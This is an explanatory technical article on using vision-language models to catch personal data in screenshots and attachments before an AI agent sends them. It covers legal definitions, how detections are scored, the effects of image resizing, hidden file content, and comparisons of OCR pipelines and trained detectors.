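# Vision-language models as judges of personal data in outgoing images and attachments

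## What a judge of outgoing images has to decide

An egress judge inspects content leaving a system and allows it, alters it, holds it for human review or blocks it. Companies have long run such checks on text, searching outgoing mail for personal data such as account numbers and addresses. AI agents, which use a language model to carry out tasks by operating software, make the job harder because they also send images. A screenshot or scan contains words only as pixels, so a filter that searches text can't find them. One remedy is to have a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, inspect the file before it is sent.

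Suppose an agent is fixing a layout fault in a company's helpdesk software. It takes a screenshot of the ticket queue, writes two sentences about overlapping columns, and attaches the screenshot to a bug report on a public tracker. One row of the queue shows a customer's name, Maria Keller, along with her ticket number, HD-48213, the date she wrote in, her employer, and a small photograph of the helpdesk worker handling the ticket. A text filter would correctly pass the two sentences because they mention nobody.

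The example is hypothetical, but agents already work this way. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now has its own web browser* (2025) describes an agent that opens a web application, reproduces a bug and can share screenshots in its pull request, the page where developers discuss a proposed change. GitHub's *visual-pr*, a plug-in for the same assistant, captures screenshots of any interface and embeds them in the pull request's description.

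### Where the check sits and what it can do

The judge runs after the agent composes the message and before the message is sent. It receives the attachment after other software converts it into a form the model can read. In a sensible design, it also receives the text of the message, the destination and the rule to apply. Without the destination, it cannot distinguish a public tracker from the support team's private one.

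If the judge allows the file, Keller's name appears on a page that anyone can open. If it redacts the file, software paints over the sensitive regions and sends the changed copy. Redaction would suit this case well, because the overlapping columns would stay visible without the name. If the judge holds the file, an employee decides what to do with it. If it blocks the file, the agent can send the report without a picture, or fill the queue with test data and take a new one.

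### What counts as personal data

Article 4(1) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in *CHAPTER I General provisions*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Its examples of identifiers include a name, an identification number, location data and an online identifier. The information does not have to be secret or embarrassing. Separate pieces of information that together lead to a particular person may also count, according to the European Commission's *What is personal data?*

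Recital 26 of the regulation, reproduced in VeraSafe's *Recital 26 Not applicable to anonymous data*, gives a test for whether someone is "identifiable". The test covers all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the controller (the organisation that determines why and how to process the data) or by someone else. Objective factors such as cost help determine which means are likely. Whether a person is identifiable therefore depends on who is looking and what else they can find out.

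The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, goes into more detail in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), released for public consultation in July. The draft treats identification as distinguishing a person from others in a given context, so that someone could treat that person differently. This may take no more than reading the document or running a web search. For published material, the readers' abilities matter. The draft cites a case about a press release, in which the EU's Court of Justice took the perspective of investigative journalists because the release was meant for them. A public bug report has an even wider readership, so a judge should probably assume a curious reader with a search engine, even if most visitors only care about the columns.

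Keller's name is easy to judge under this test, but the ticket number is harder because the company can look up HD-48213 and find her, while a stranger cannot. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the current reading, which follows a Court of Justice ruling, is that the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient who has no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. This distinction doesn't matter while the name and number appear in the same row of the screenshot, because every reader can connect them. It matters once a redaction tool masks the name and leaves the number. A stranger then can't identify Keller, but a rogue employee with access to the helpdesk can, and the EDPB lists rogue employees among the people whose means may count.

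EU law on what counts as personal data is also not settled. In October 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that it keeps the definition of personal data and adds wording on when someone is identifiable. By contrast, The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the campaign group noyb, reports that user IDs and similar pseudonyms would regularly fall outside the GDPR. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position. Until the law is settled, treating ticket numbers as personal data is the safer rule, and it has little downside in a bug report that does not need them.

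### Three groups of identifiers

A legal test of this kind is too abstract for software, which needs a list of things to look for. *LeakageBench* (Vijaya Kumar, Venkatesh and Yamshchikov, 2026) provides one. The benchmark consists of 500 page images from business documents, on which two of the three researchers marked 11,954 items and sorted nearly all of them into three groups.

Direct identifiers are enough on their own to identify or contact a person. They include postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and names such as "Maria Keller". Linkage keys are numbers or codes, such as customer, policy and case numbers, that lead to a person through a record system. HD-48213 is a linkage key. Contextual identifiers help to identify a person when combined with other details. They include dates, locations and names of organisations, such as the day Keller wrote in and the name of her employer.

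A combination of details can identify someone even when each detail alone does not. The EDPB gives the example of a street where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person does both. *WEBPII* (Zhao, 2026), a benchmark of personal data in web screenshots, cites earlier research in which four card transactions, each reduced to merchant and date, were enough to re-identify 90% of 1.1 million people. If Keller's employer has six staff, the date and the company name may be enough for a colleague to identify her.

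Contextual identifiers are hard for a judge to handle because they are so common. They make up 7,400 of the items in LeakageBench, and 6,490 of those are dates. A judge that stopped every file containing a date would stop most business documents. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues count direct identifiers and linkage keys as critical. They do not assume that a contextual identifier is personal data on its own, and they leave its masking to the policy in force.

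Other sources group identifiers differently. The EDPB lists ID numbers and reference codes alongside names as direct identifiers. Zhao groups order and tracking numbers with delivery dates as "extended identifiers". Scores from different benchmarks can therefore be based on different definitions of what a tool had to find. The LeakageBench grouping has a practical advantage for a judge because it separates information a stranger can use at once from information that is useful only with access to somebody's records.

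The colleague's photograph fits none of the three groups as LeakageBench defines them, because their labels all describe text. It is still personal data, since the EDPB counts a picture of a person as information about that person. Anyone who knows the colleague will recognise the face, so a judge should treat the photograph like a direct identifier.

### Three kinds of tool

An optical character recognition (OCR) pipeline first turns the pixels into characters and records a box around each word. A second program then searches the characters for personal data, using patterns, a trained language model or both. To redact, the pipeline locates each match on the page by merging the boxes around its words. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues tested several such pipelines, including Microsoft's open-source Presidio. On the helpdesk screenshot, such a pipeline can find "Maria Keller" if OCR reads the characters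 correctly and the search program recognises the name. It can find HD-48213 only if someone has given it a category for ticket numbers. The photograph yields no characters, so the pipeline cannot find personal data in it.

A trained detector is a small vision model that learns from examples to draw boxes around chosen kinds of content, and it produces no text. Zhao trained one, WebRedact, on synthetic pictures of shopping sites, with the correct boxes taken from each page's code. It has only two classes, one for text elements, including personal details, product descriptions and order information, and one for product images. Such a detector can mark the cell that holds Keller's name without recording what the cell says. What it can detect depends on its training examples, and training on product images gives little reason to expect that it would detect a colleague's face.

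A VLM takes an image and a written instruction and answers in text, so the same model can reply "block", transcribe the row, or give the coordinates of a box. LeakageBench listed all the categories in the prompt and asked for the type, value, confidence and box of each item, then used software to convert the boxes to pixel positions. An operator who wants to cover ticket numbers or faces can add a line to the instruction without training the model. The input also includes the column heading "Customer" and the picture beside it, so the model can in principle take them into account. However, the model writes box coordinates as text, and an answer in the wrong format may contain no usable box.

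### Verdict, reading and localisation

All three kinds of tool are called "detection", but the term covers three different tasks: deciding whether a file may go out (the verdict), transcribing what it says (reading), and marking where the personal data lies (localisation).

A tool can do one of these tasks well and another badly. A VLM might answer correctly that the screenshot exposes a customer, then return a box that covers only half of her surname. It might misread Keller as Keiler, which makes the transcript wrong but doesn't affect the verdict or the mask. An OCR pipeline can transcribe HD-48213 perfectly and still let it through because it has no matching category. A trained detector can outline every cell in the row exactly but provide no basis for telling a real customer from a name in the test data.

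Which of these failures matters depends on what the operator wants to do with the file. Blocking it or holding it for review requires only a verdict, although a reviewer works faster if the suspicious region is marked. Allowing it also requires a verdict, but a more demanding one, because the judge must conclude that no part of the image exposes anyone. Redaction requires locating every identifier. Reading the text helps with these tasks when the decision depends on the exact words, for instance when the judge must decide whether a name belongs to a customer or to the public author of the bug report.

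Blocking an image requires finding only one identifier, while redacting it safely requires finding all of them. Suppose that a tool finds each identifier with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, and that the screenshot contains three (the name, the number and the face). The tool has a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.1³) of finding at least one, but only about a 73% chance (0.9³) of finding all three. With nine identifiers, close to the LeakageBench average of 8.63 critical ones per page, the chance of finding them all falls to 39%. These figures illustrate only the direction of the difference, because real errors are not independent (blur, for example, makes every identifier in an image harder to find). Blocking on a single hit also raises the risk of false alarms, because any harmless string on the page could trigger one.

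Most of the published evidence concerns localisation. LeakageBench and WEBPII both score bounding boxes, and neither tests whether a system can decide if a page may go out. A poor result on either is therefore direct evidence about redaction but much weaker evidence about blocking.

### Counting the errors

A judge can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a file or identifier that exposes personal data but that the judge passes as safe. A false block, or false positive, is a harmless file that the judge stops. For example, if 10 of 100 outgoing images expose personal data, and the judge stops 12 images, including 8 of those 10, it has made 2 misses and 4 false blocks.

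Recall is the share of real exposures that the judge catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 8 of 12, or 67%. Many papers combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.73 in this example.

Precision depends heavily on how rare exposures are. If the same judge, with the same error rates, checks 1,000 images of which 10 expose someone, it still catches 8, but it now stops 44 of the 990 harmless ones, and precision drops to 15%. Precision measured on a test set full of personal data will therefore overstate how precise the judge is on daily traffic that is mostly harmless.

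The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. A false positive hides useful content or delays a report, but Vijaya Kumar and colleagues argue that one false negative can make a page unsafe to release. They therefore treat recall as the main safety concern, and alongside average scores they count the pages on which any identifier stays exposed. Recall also depends on whether identifiers or files are counted. A tool that finds the name and the face in the helpdesk screenshot but misses the ticket number has a recall of two thirds on identifiers. If one hit is enough to block the file, its recall on files is 100%.

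Localisation needs a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover together. A perfect fit scores 1. If Keller's name fills a box 100 pixels wide and 20 high, the true area is 2,000 square pixels. Three imperfect predictions score as follows.

| Predicted box | Overlap | Combined area | IoU | Part of the name still visible |
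|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 20 pixels too far right | 1,600 | 2,400 | 0.67 | First fifth |
| Correct start, 20 pixels too short | 1,600 | 2,000 | 0.80 | Last fifth |
| 120 by 30 pixels, around the whole name | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.56 | None |

Vijaya Kumar and colleagues use 0.75 as their main IoU threshold. At that threshold, the only match is the second box, which leaves the end of the surname showing, while the third box fails despite hiding everything. They acknowledge that IoU does not directly measure how many pixels a mask covers on skewed or irregular regions. Based on the table, plain rectangles seem to have the same problem, so an operator who plans to redact should also check whether any characters remain legible under the mask.

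## How an attachment becomes something the model can read

Before a VLM can judge an attachment, other software converts the file into tokens, the units of input that a language model processes. This conversion can lose information that the recipient will still receive. If it shrinks Maria Keller's name until it is illegible, or skips the page it is on, the model judges the attachment without seeing the name.

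### From file to tokens

The software first identifies the file type. It should use the opening bytes of the file rather than the extension, because an agent can name a file anything. It then unpacks ZIP archives and modern Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, which are themselves ZIP archives of text, settings and pictures. If a password stops the software from opening a file, the model can't judge the contents, and the sensible default is to hold the file.

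Next, a renderer draws each page as an image or splits an animation into frames. The software shrinks any image that exceeds the model's limits and divides it into small squares called patches (some older models use larger squares called tiles). The patches become tokens, and the model receives them together with the written instruction.

A model provider's service can do much of the conversion, using a method that depends on the file type. For a PDF, the service behind the Claude models turns every page into an image and adds the text extracted from that page, according to Anthropic's *PDF support*. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same pairing of image and text for its GPT models, and Google's *Document understanding* describes it for Gemini 3.

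These services extract less from Office files than from PDFs. OpenAI extracts only the text of Word and PowerPoint files, leaving out embedded images, and Google also reduces formats other than PDF to plain text. If the agent pasted its helpdesk screenshot into a Word document and the operator passed that document straight to one of these services, the judge would receive the two sentences about overlapping columns but not the picture. OpenAI advises converting such files to PDF first. For spreadsheets, its service parses up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet, so the judge would miss a customer in row 1,001.

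### What resizing does to small type

Suppose the helpdesk screenshot is 3,840 pixels wide and the letters in the ticket queue are 12 pixels tall. Reducing the image to 1,920 pixels wide makes the letters 6 pixels tall. A letter that filled a grid of 12 by 8 pixels now fills one of 6 by 4, which leaves 24 pixels instead of 96 to distinguish it from other letters.

How much an image shrinks depends on the provider, model and settings. Anthropic's *Vision* counts one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and 2,576 pixels on the longer side, while older models accept up to 1,568 tokens and 1,568 pixels. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and, for its recent models, bills 1.2 tokens per patch. Its "detail" setting controls the resizing. Google's *Media resolution* gives a token budget for each image but not the resulting pixel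 size.

The table applies the October 2026 rules to a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screenshot with 12-pixel letters. The Claude sizes and token counts come directly from Anthropic, and the GPT figures are calculated from OpenAI's formulas.

| Model and setting | Size after resizing | Letter height | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 8.1 pixels | 4,784 |
| Older Claude models | 1,456 × 819 | 4.6 pixels | 1,560 |
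| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3,840 × 2,160 | 12 pixels | 9,792 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | 2,104 × 1,184 | 6.6 pixels | 2,931 |
| GPT-5.1, "high" (tiles) | 1,365 × 768 | 4.3 pixels | 910 |
| Gemini 3 and 4, default | Not given | Not given | About 1,120 |

The same screenshot can therefore reach one model at full size and another at little more than a third of its width. GPT-6 Astra also has a "low" setting, which is unsuitable for an egress judge because it fits the image within 512 by 512 pixels and would leave these letters less than 2 pixels tall. OpenRouter's *Choosing the Optimal Image Input Detail Level in LLMs*, a vendor's own test on 1,730 visual reasoning questions, found that low detail reduced the accuracy of non-reasoning models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, on text-heavy images.

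Long screenshots lose more detail than wide ones. A scrolling screenshot of a web page might measure 1,280 by 8,000 pixels. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* publishes the resizing code, which would shrink this image to 412 by 2,576 pixels for a recent Claude model and reduce 12-pixel letters to under 4 pixels. The resized image would use 1,380 tokens, far below the limit, so a low token count doesn't show that an image kept its full resolution.

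By default the service shrinks the image without reporting an error. Anthropic lets the caller turn this off, in which case the service rejects an oversized image and returns the largest size it will accept. OpenAI rejects any image that still needs more than 30,000 patches after its resizing rules. For example, according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6,000 by 6,000 image on GPT-5.6 fails at original detail but fits at high detail. Automatically retrying at high detail would produce an answer, but about an image 1,600 pixels wide in which 12-pixel letters have shrunk to about 3 pixels. Cutting the rejected image into smaller pieces would be safer.

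Resizing also affects redaction. Claude returns box coordinates as pixel positions in the resized image, so on an older model the software has to multiply them by about 2.6 to place a mask on the original screenshot. Otherwise, the mask lands on the wrong part of the queue. Gemini models use a grid from 0 to 1,000, according to Google's *Image understanding*. On this screenshot, one horizontal step of that grid covers almost 4 pixels, which is a reason to add a margin around every mask.

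### What tiling and zooming restore

The operator can cut the screenshot into four quarters of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and send each as a separate image. A recent Claude model receives every quarter at full size, so the letters stay 12 pixels tall. The four quarters take 10,764 tokens (2,691 each), compared with 4,784 for the whole screenshot shrunk to fit. Older Claude models would shrink the quarters too, but eight pieces of 960 by 1,080 pixels fit within their limits and take 10,920 tokens in total.

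Cutting the screenshot into pieces without overlap can split a name in two. If neighbouring pieces overlap by 100 pixels, any word narrower than that appears whole in at least one piece, but the total rises to 11,644 tokens. Tiling also separates text from its context. The piece that holds Keller's name may lack the column heading "Customer", which gives the model less reason to treat her as a customer. Sending the shrunken screenshot along with the pieces restores the layout but adds another 4,784 tokens.

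Zooming in uses fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* recommends having the model locate a region, having software crop it, and then asking the model a narrower question about the crop. A crop of 600 by 200 pixels around Keller's row would take only 176 tokens on Claude. The software has to cut it from the original file, because enlarging the shrunken copy does not restore lost detail.

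The model has to notice a region before it can zoom in on it. In OpenAI's example, the developer already knows that the form contains a licence plate. An egress judge doesn't know whether an image contains any personal data, so it may never zoom in on a name that looks like a smudge in the first pass. Tiling avoids this problem because the model inspects every part of the image in the same way. It therefore seems the better default for dense screenshots, with zooming reserved for strings that the model has found but cannot read with confidence.

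### How well models read small type

The heights in the table matter only if models fail at those sizes, and recent measurements suggest that some do. *Know When to Zoom* (2026) tested how small text can be before a provider's resizing makes it unreadable. On the smallest canvas, where shrinking has the least effect, the smallest text each model could read was 6 pixels or less. On the two largest canvases, which most settings shrink, the text had to be bigger. Wherever a service shrank the image, text size measured in the tokens that reached the model explained the results better than size in original pixels. This supports calculating letter height after resizing, as the table does.

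The readable size in that test is roughly the size at which half the readings are correct. A judge that misreads half the names is of little use, so operators need letters somewhat larger than that. A recent Claude model would receive 8-pixel letters, which may be safe, but an older one would receive 4.6-pixel letters, which look doubtful.

A model may also need larger letters to use text than to recognise it. *VLMs Read Aloud* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on questions it had answered correctly from plain text, this time showing the text as an image at different character heights. Recognition rose from 49% at 9 pixels to 86% at 15. But the model answered 64% of the questions from the image at 15 pixels, and it needed 24 pixels, with 2.6 times as many image tokens, to reach 81%. When it worked from its own transcript of the 15-pixel text, it answered 79%, using about 200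 extra text tokens. A 32-billion-parameter version recognised slightly more at 15 pixels (88%), but the gap between recognising and using the text remained.

These were general questions, not judgments about personal data, but the result suggests having the judge transcribe the visible text before it decides, as a simple precaution. However, transcribing first lowered accuracy by 8.3 points when the answer depended only on pictures, so the photograph of Keller's helpdesk contact needs a separate question.

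The same work tested pages from long documents. At 144 dots per inch, the model did as well from the page image as from its transcript. At 48 dots per inch, where 12-point type is only 8 pixels high, it did 25.8 points worse from the image than from the transcript on questions about text. Resizing can leave an office scan between these two resolutions. In Anthropic's example, older Claude models receive an A4 page scanned at 130 dots per inch as an image of 924 by 1,307 pixels, or about 112 dots per inch. Ten-point type on that page is about 16 pixels high, which is comfortably legible, but six-point small print is about 9 pixels high, the height at which Qwen3-VL-8B recognised only half of what it was shown.

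Larger text and higher resolution do not always help. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which compares questions posed as text with the same questions posed as images, found that very small fonts hurt performance and 32- to 48-point type usually improved it, but larger type sometimes lowered it slightly. Google advises that quality on PDFs typically levels off at its medium setting of 560 tokens a page. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) tested models on the same images at a quarter, half, full and double size. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did best at full size and lost more than 12 points at quarter size. GPT-5.2 also lost 4.4 points at double size. The questions were about typeface properties such as font and colour, so the results are only indirect evidence about reading names, but they are a reason to test enlargement before relying on it.

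When text is illegible, a model may return something plausible instead of reporting that it cannot read it. Anthropic warns that Claude may "hallucinate or make mistakes" on low-quality, rotated or very small images, but gives no rate. *Towards Selection of Large Multimodal Models as Engines* (Truong, Jimenez Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports a case from tiny crops of medical images in which the date 20160730 was read as 28168730. A misread character often doesn't change the verdict, but 28168730 no longer looks like a date, so a judge that searches its own transcript for dates would miss it. The operator should therefore instruct the model to mark unreadable strings as unreadable, and should hold files that contain them.

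### What a rendered page leaves out

Even a model that reads perfectly can read only what the renderer draws. The file can also contain other material, and finding it requires software that reads the file's structure.

| Hidden content | Why the image lacks it | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata, such as an author's name or a photograph's location | The file stores it beside the picture | A metadata reader |
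| PDF text under a black box | The box covers the characters without deleting them | Text extraction, followed by a search for personal data |
| Hidden sheets, rows and columns | The spreadsheet program does not draw them | A parser that reads every cell whatever its visibility |
| Speaker notes | The slide image excludes them | A parser that reads the notes stored with each slide |
| Cropped parts of a picture | The document can keep the whole picture and store only the crop settings | A parser that finds the crop settings and extracts the full picture |
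| Pages or frames that nobody sampled | The renderer never drew them | A comparison of the file's page or frame count with the number of images judged |

Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models receive no image metadata. OpenAI's models do not process the original file name either, although readers of a public bug tracker may well see it. If the agent calls its screenshot "maria-keller-ticket.png", redacting the picture achieves little. An ordinary text filter on the file name would catch this.

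Whether the judge can find text under a black box depends on how the operator submits the PDF. If the operator renders the pages and sends only images, the judge receives the box but not the text under it. If the operator sends the PDF itself, all three providers also extract its text for the model, and this should include any characters left under the box. Sending the PDF helps with the verdict but complicates redaction, because Anthropic converts the pages to images at dimensions the caller does not control, so the software cannot reliably map the model's bounding boxes back to the page. An operator who needs both the hidden text and accurate locations can render the pages locally to locate the data and extract the text separately.

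The easiest gap to overlook is content the model never receives. Anthropic's service uses only the first frame of an animated image, so an animation that opens on a blank login screen and shows the ticket queue two seconds later would pass. Claude accepts up to 600 PDF pages per request (100 with smaller context windows), and Gemini accepts up to 1,000. If a judge checks only the first pages of a longer file and then allows the whole file, the remaining pages are sent unchecked.

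### Judging the file that will be sent

These gaps arise because the copy the model inspects differs from the file the recipient opens. Suppose the software converts a slide deck to images for the judge, the judge allows it, and the agent emails the original deck. The verdict is correct for the slides but does not cover the speaker notes. The same problem arises if the agent edits or re-exports a file after approval. To prevent this, the software can compute a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file's exact bytes, when the model judges the file. The gateway that sends messages then refuses any file whose fingerprint doesn't match.

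A matching fingerprint proves that the file has not changed, but the notes may still be inside it. Flattening removes them. The software renders every page as pixels, saves those pixels to a new file without copying the old metadata, and uses that file for both judging and sending. A flattened PDF has no text layer under its black boxes, and a flattened slide deck has no notes or cropped picture areas. Hidden sheets disappear too, because the new file contains only what the renderer drew. The software should use a lossless format such as PNG, since heavy JPEG compression can make text harder for the model to read.

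If a flattened screenshot is still 3,840 pixels wide, the provider may shrink it for the judge while the recipient gets every pixel. The operator can avoid this by flattening to a size that the model accepts unchanged, 2,576 by 1,449 pixels for a recent Claude model, and sending that smaller copy. The model and the recipient would then have the same pixels, though a person may still be able to read letters that the model cannot. Overlapping columns in the bug report would still be obvious at this size.

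Flattening makes a document less useful. Recipients cannot search or copy the text of a flattened PDF, screen readers cannot read it aloud without OCR, and a flattened spreadsheet has no working formulas. A screenshot loses almost nothing when flattened, so flattening is a good default for screenshots. If a colleague needs to edit a spreadsheet, the operator has to send the original and run the structural checks on it.

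## Text-extraction pipelines and trained detectors compared with vision-language models

Once the operator has an image that matches what the recipient will get, a tool has to find the personal data in it. A VLM can attempt this in one step. OCR pipelines and trained detectors are older and easier to examine part by part, so a VLM is worth adding only if it beats them or handles cases they cannot. Most published comparisons score how well a tool locates personal data in an image rather than its overall verdict on the image.

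### How an OCR pipeline passes on its errors

An OCR pipeline finds text, recognises the characters, classifies the strings, and maps the flagged ones back to boxes in the image. Each stage relies mainly on the output of the previous one, so an early error often carries through to the end.

The program finds text by scanning the image for areas that look like writing and drawing a box around each word or line. If it misses Maria Keller's row because the letters are pale grey on white, the later stages never receive her name. *Masking Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on removing patient data from medical images, builds its redaction mask from OCR results, so the mask omits any identifier that the OCR program misses.

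Badly placed text boxes cause subtler problems. *Exploring AI-based System Design for Pixel-level Protected Health Information Detection* (Truong, Baltruschat et al., 2025), a study from the drug company Bayer, shows an image in which the open-source OCR program EasyOCR put the word "Physician" in one box and the name "Charlotte Lu" in another. The study counted patients' names as protected but not doctors' names, and the split left the classifier without the label that identified this name as a doctor's.

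The recognition stage turns each region into characters, usually with a confidence value. The effect of a wrong character depends on how the next stage checks the text. If the program reads HD-48213 as HD-4B213, a pattern for two letters, a hyphen and five digits no longer matches, and the ticket number goes undetected. A large language model can often classify the text correctly despite the error. In the Bayer study, EasyOCR produced the line "Pationt leutificr 51877", and GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, still classified it as a patient identifier.

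There are three common ways to classify the strings. Patterns match fixed formats such as email addresses. A named-entity model is a small language model trained to label stretches of text by type, such as people, places or organisations. Microsoft's Presidio combines such a model with patterns. A large language model receives the strings together with a written definition of what to look for, which the operator can edit to change what the model flags. However, Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues found that garbled names occasionally resembled words on a blocklist, which caused the request to GPT-4o to fail.

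A flagged string is easy to locate in the image when it fills its box. But if a phone number sits in the middle of a sentence and the OCR program has returned one box for the whole line, the software has to mask the entire line or estimate where the number begins. Even a correct box may be a little tight, so *Masking Is Not Enough* enlarges each one slightly to cover the pixels at the edges of the letters.

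### How a trained detector works

YOLOv11, the detector in the Bayer study, has three parts. The backbone extracts visual features from the image, the neck combines those features at several scales so the model can detect both small and large objects, and the heads output boxes, each with a class and a confidence value. The operator discards boxes below a chosen confidence threshold, and a higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but more misses.

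The detector learns from images with the correct boxes already marked. Truong, Baltruschat and colleagues made 6,000 such images by printing artificial text on scans and plain backgrounds in varied fonts, sizes, colours and positions. They wanted the detector to learn what a line of text looks like, whatever it says. The detector also worked well on types of scan it had not been trained on, such as ultrasound and mammography.

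A detector can work on a very small copy of the image because it does not have to read the text. WebRedact, the detector that Zhao trained on shopping pages, takes an input of 640 by 640 pixels, and a larger version takes 1,280 by 1,280. If software shrinks the helpdesk screenshot from 3,840 pixels wide to 640, its 12-pixel letters become 2 pixels tall. Nobody could read Keller's name at that size, but its cell may still look like one that contains text.

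Two cells with text of similar length look much the same to a detector that does not read the text. The detector can miss a field, cut a box short, draw one box around two fields or assign the wrong class. Later stages cannot catch these errors by checking the words, because no text has been extracted.

### The scores on synthetic shopping pages

WEBPII, Zhao's benchmark from March 2026, directly compares detectors with OCR pipelines. It has 44,865 images and 993,461 bounding boxes. Zhao collected screenshots from shopping sites and had Claude Opus 4.5 rebuild each page as working code, with placeholders for the names, addresses, products and prices. Software then filled the placeholders with 25 sets of invented data and used the browser to locate each item on the page. A person reviewed the results, and 39% of the 408 layouts needed corrections.

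In the main test, the detectors were trained on other companies' pages and evaluated on Amazon pages, whose design was not in the training data. The measure is mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5, or mAP@50. For each class of object, the evaluation software goes through the predicted boxes from most to least confident. A prediction is a hit if it has an IoU of at least 0.5 with a true box that has not yet been matched. At each hit, the software records the precision so far. It then averages these values over all the true boxes, counting zero for any box that no prediction matched.

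Suppose there are four true boxes and four predictions, and every prediction except the third is a hit. Precision is 1 at the first hit, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the last. The unmatched true box adds a zero, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. The mAP is the mean of the average precision over all classes, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that a system finds 75% of the items.

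The 0.5 threshold is also lenient for redaction. The three imperfect boxes around Keller's name in the earlier example had IoUs of 0.67, 0.80 and 0.56, so all three would count as hits, even though two of them leave a fifth of her name visible.

| System | Method | mAP@50 on Amazon pages |
|---|---|---|
| Tesseract with Presidio | OCR, then patterns and a named-entity model | 0.183 |
| LayoutLMv3 with GPT-4o-mini | A document model that uses text and layout, then a language model | 0.357 |
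| WebRedact | Trained detector, 640 × 640 pixels | 0.753 |
| WebRedact-Large | Trained detector, 1,280 × 1,280 pixels | 0.842 |

The smaller detector scores more than twice as high as the best text pipeline, but this doesn't show that it can tell personal data from harmless text. The detectors learned only two classes, and the text class mixes personal details with product descriptions, so drawing a box around the description of a kettle counts as much as drawing one around the buyer's address. Zhao acknowledges that labelling all products and orders as potentially identifying may lead to over-redaction.

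The detector's lead over the best text pipeline also shrinks, to 0.471 against 0.357, when both are scored only on text in pages with completed forms. Zhao scored the pipelines only on those pages and left out product images because OCR cannot find them. The detector's 0.753 is an average over completed, half-completed and empty forms. On completed pages alone it scored 0.663, the mean of 0.855 for product images and 0.471 for text.

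Some of that remaining lead comes from how the benchmark draws its boxes. OCR programs tend to return one box per word, while WEBPII marks whole fields. If "Maria" takes up 40 pixels of a name field 100 pixels wide and "Keller" takes up 48, neither word covers half of the field, so both predictions fail at a threshold of 0.5. Masking both words would still hide the whole name. Zhao tried three OCR programs with GPT-4o-mini as the classifier, and the scores stayed between 0.286 and 0.329. He concludes that the mismatch between word boxes and field boxes limits the pipelines more than OCR quality does.

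### Where OCR with a language model went wrong

The three OCR programs had similar overall scores but made different errors. With PaddleOCR, 79% of the flagged items were correct, but the pipeline found only 31% of the items it should have. With Tesseract, both figures were close to 50%. An operator who cares most about avoiding misses would prefer Tesseract, even though its mAP was slightly lower.

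On pages with few items to find, the OCR program misread footer text or company names, and GPT-4o-mini flagged the garbled strings as sensitive. On crowded pages, the software had to split the text across several requests, and the model overlooked relevant fields among long product listings. It also confused personal names with brands and streets ("Kelsey" could be any of these) and missed some gift messages, which can name both the sender and the recipient.

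Presidio did worse, at 0.176 to 0.183, whichever OCR program supplied the text. Question-answering models, which take a query such as "What is the customer name?", reached 0.139 at best. They return one answer per question, so they would miss one of the two names on a page that shows both a buyer and a gift recipient.

These results are limited evidence about judging personal data because GPT-4o-mini was instructed to flag product names, prices and ratings as well as names and addresses. It was also told to skip only interface labels such as "Add to cart" and to flag anything doubtful. Following these instructions would block nearly every shopping page. If the scoring required everything on that list to be flagged, Presidio was penalized for correctly ignoring prices.

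Neither the main comparison nor LeakageBench tests a trained detector and a frontier VLM on the same page images. The main comparison included no frontier VLM that received page images, since GPT-4o-mini was given only extracted text. For LeakageBench, Vijaya Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and two open VLMs for boxes directly from page images, but left out trained layout models because the benchmark has no training set.

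### The same kind of pipeline on real web pages

The security study *The Tragedy of Convenience* (Danish, Sobrados and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare look at how such a pipeline performs on real pages, most of which expose nobody. The researchers collected links that companies had sent by text message to publicly readable phone numbers, and checked whether the linked pages exposed a customer's data. PaddleOCR extracted the text from 87,080 distinct screenshots, and gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, classified it. The result is close to a verdict on each page, but it covers whether the page exposed someone, not whether a particular recipient should get it.

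The model flagged 1,916 screenshots. Two reviewers checked each of them and confirmed 553, a precision of 29%. If every unflagged page was harmless, the pipeline raised a false alarm on only 1.6% of harmless pages, but there were so many harmless pages that false alarms outnumbered real exposures. Nearly three quarters of the screenshots came from links to the messaging service Telegram, mostly for login codes, so a company's more varied images could produce a higher false-alarm rate.

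Many of the false alarms were real names, email addresses and postal addresses, but they belonged to developers, companies or other public entities, and the reviewers were looking for data about the customer who had been sent the link. Others came from sample data, partly masked email addresses, or forms that asked for personal details. All of these alarms would have been false even if the OCR program had read the text perfectly. The reviewers did not check the unflagged screenshots, so the number of misses is unknown.

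Danish and colleagues considered giving the screenshots to a multimodal model but decided against it because the data they were looking for was mostly text, and the model would have had to read and classify it at the same time. A VLM might have avoided some of the false alarms by using visual context, such as an address's position in a page footer beside a company logo, but they did not test this.

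### Letting the VLM do the reading

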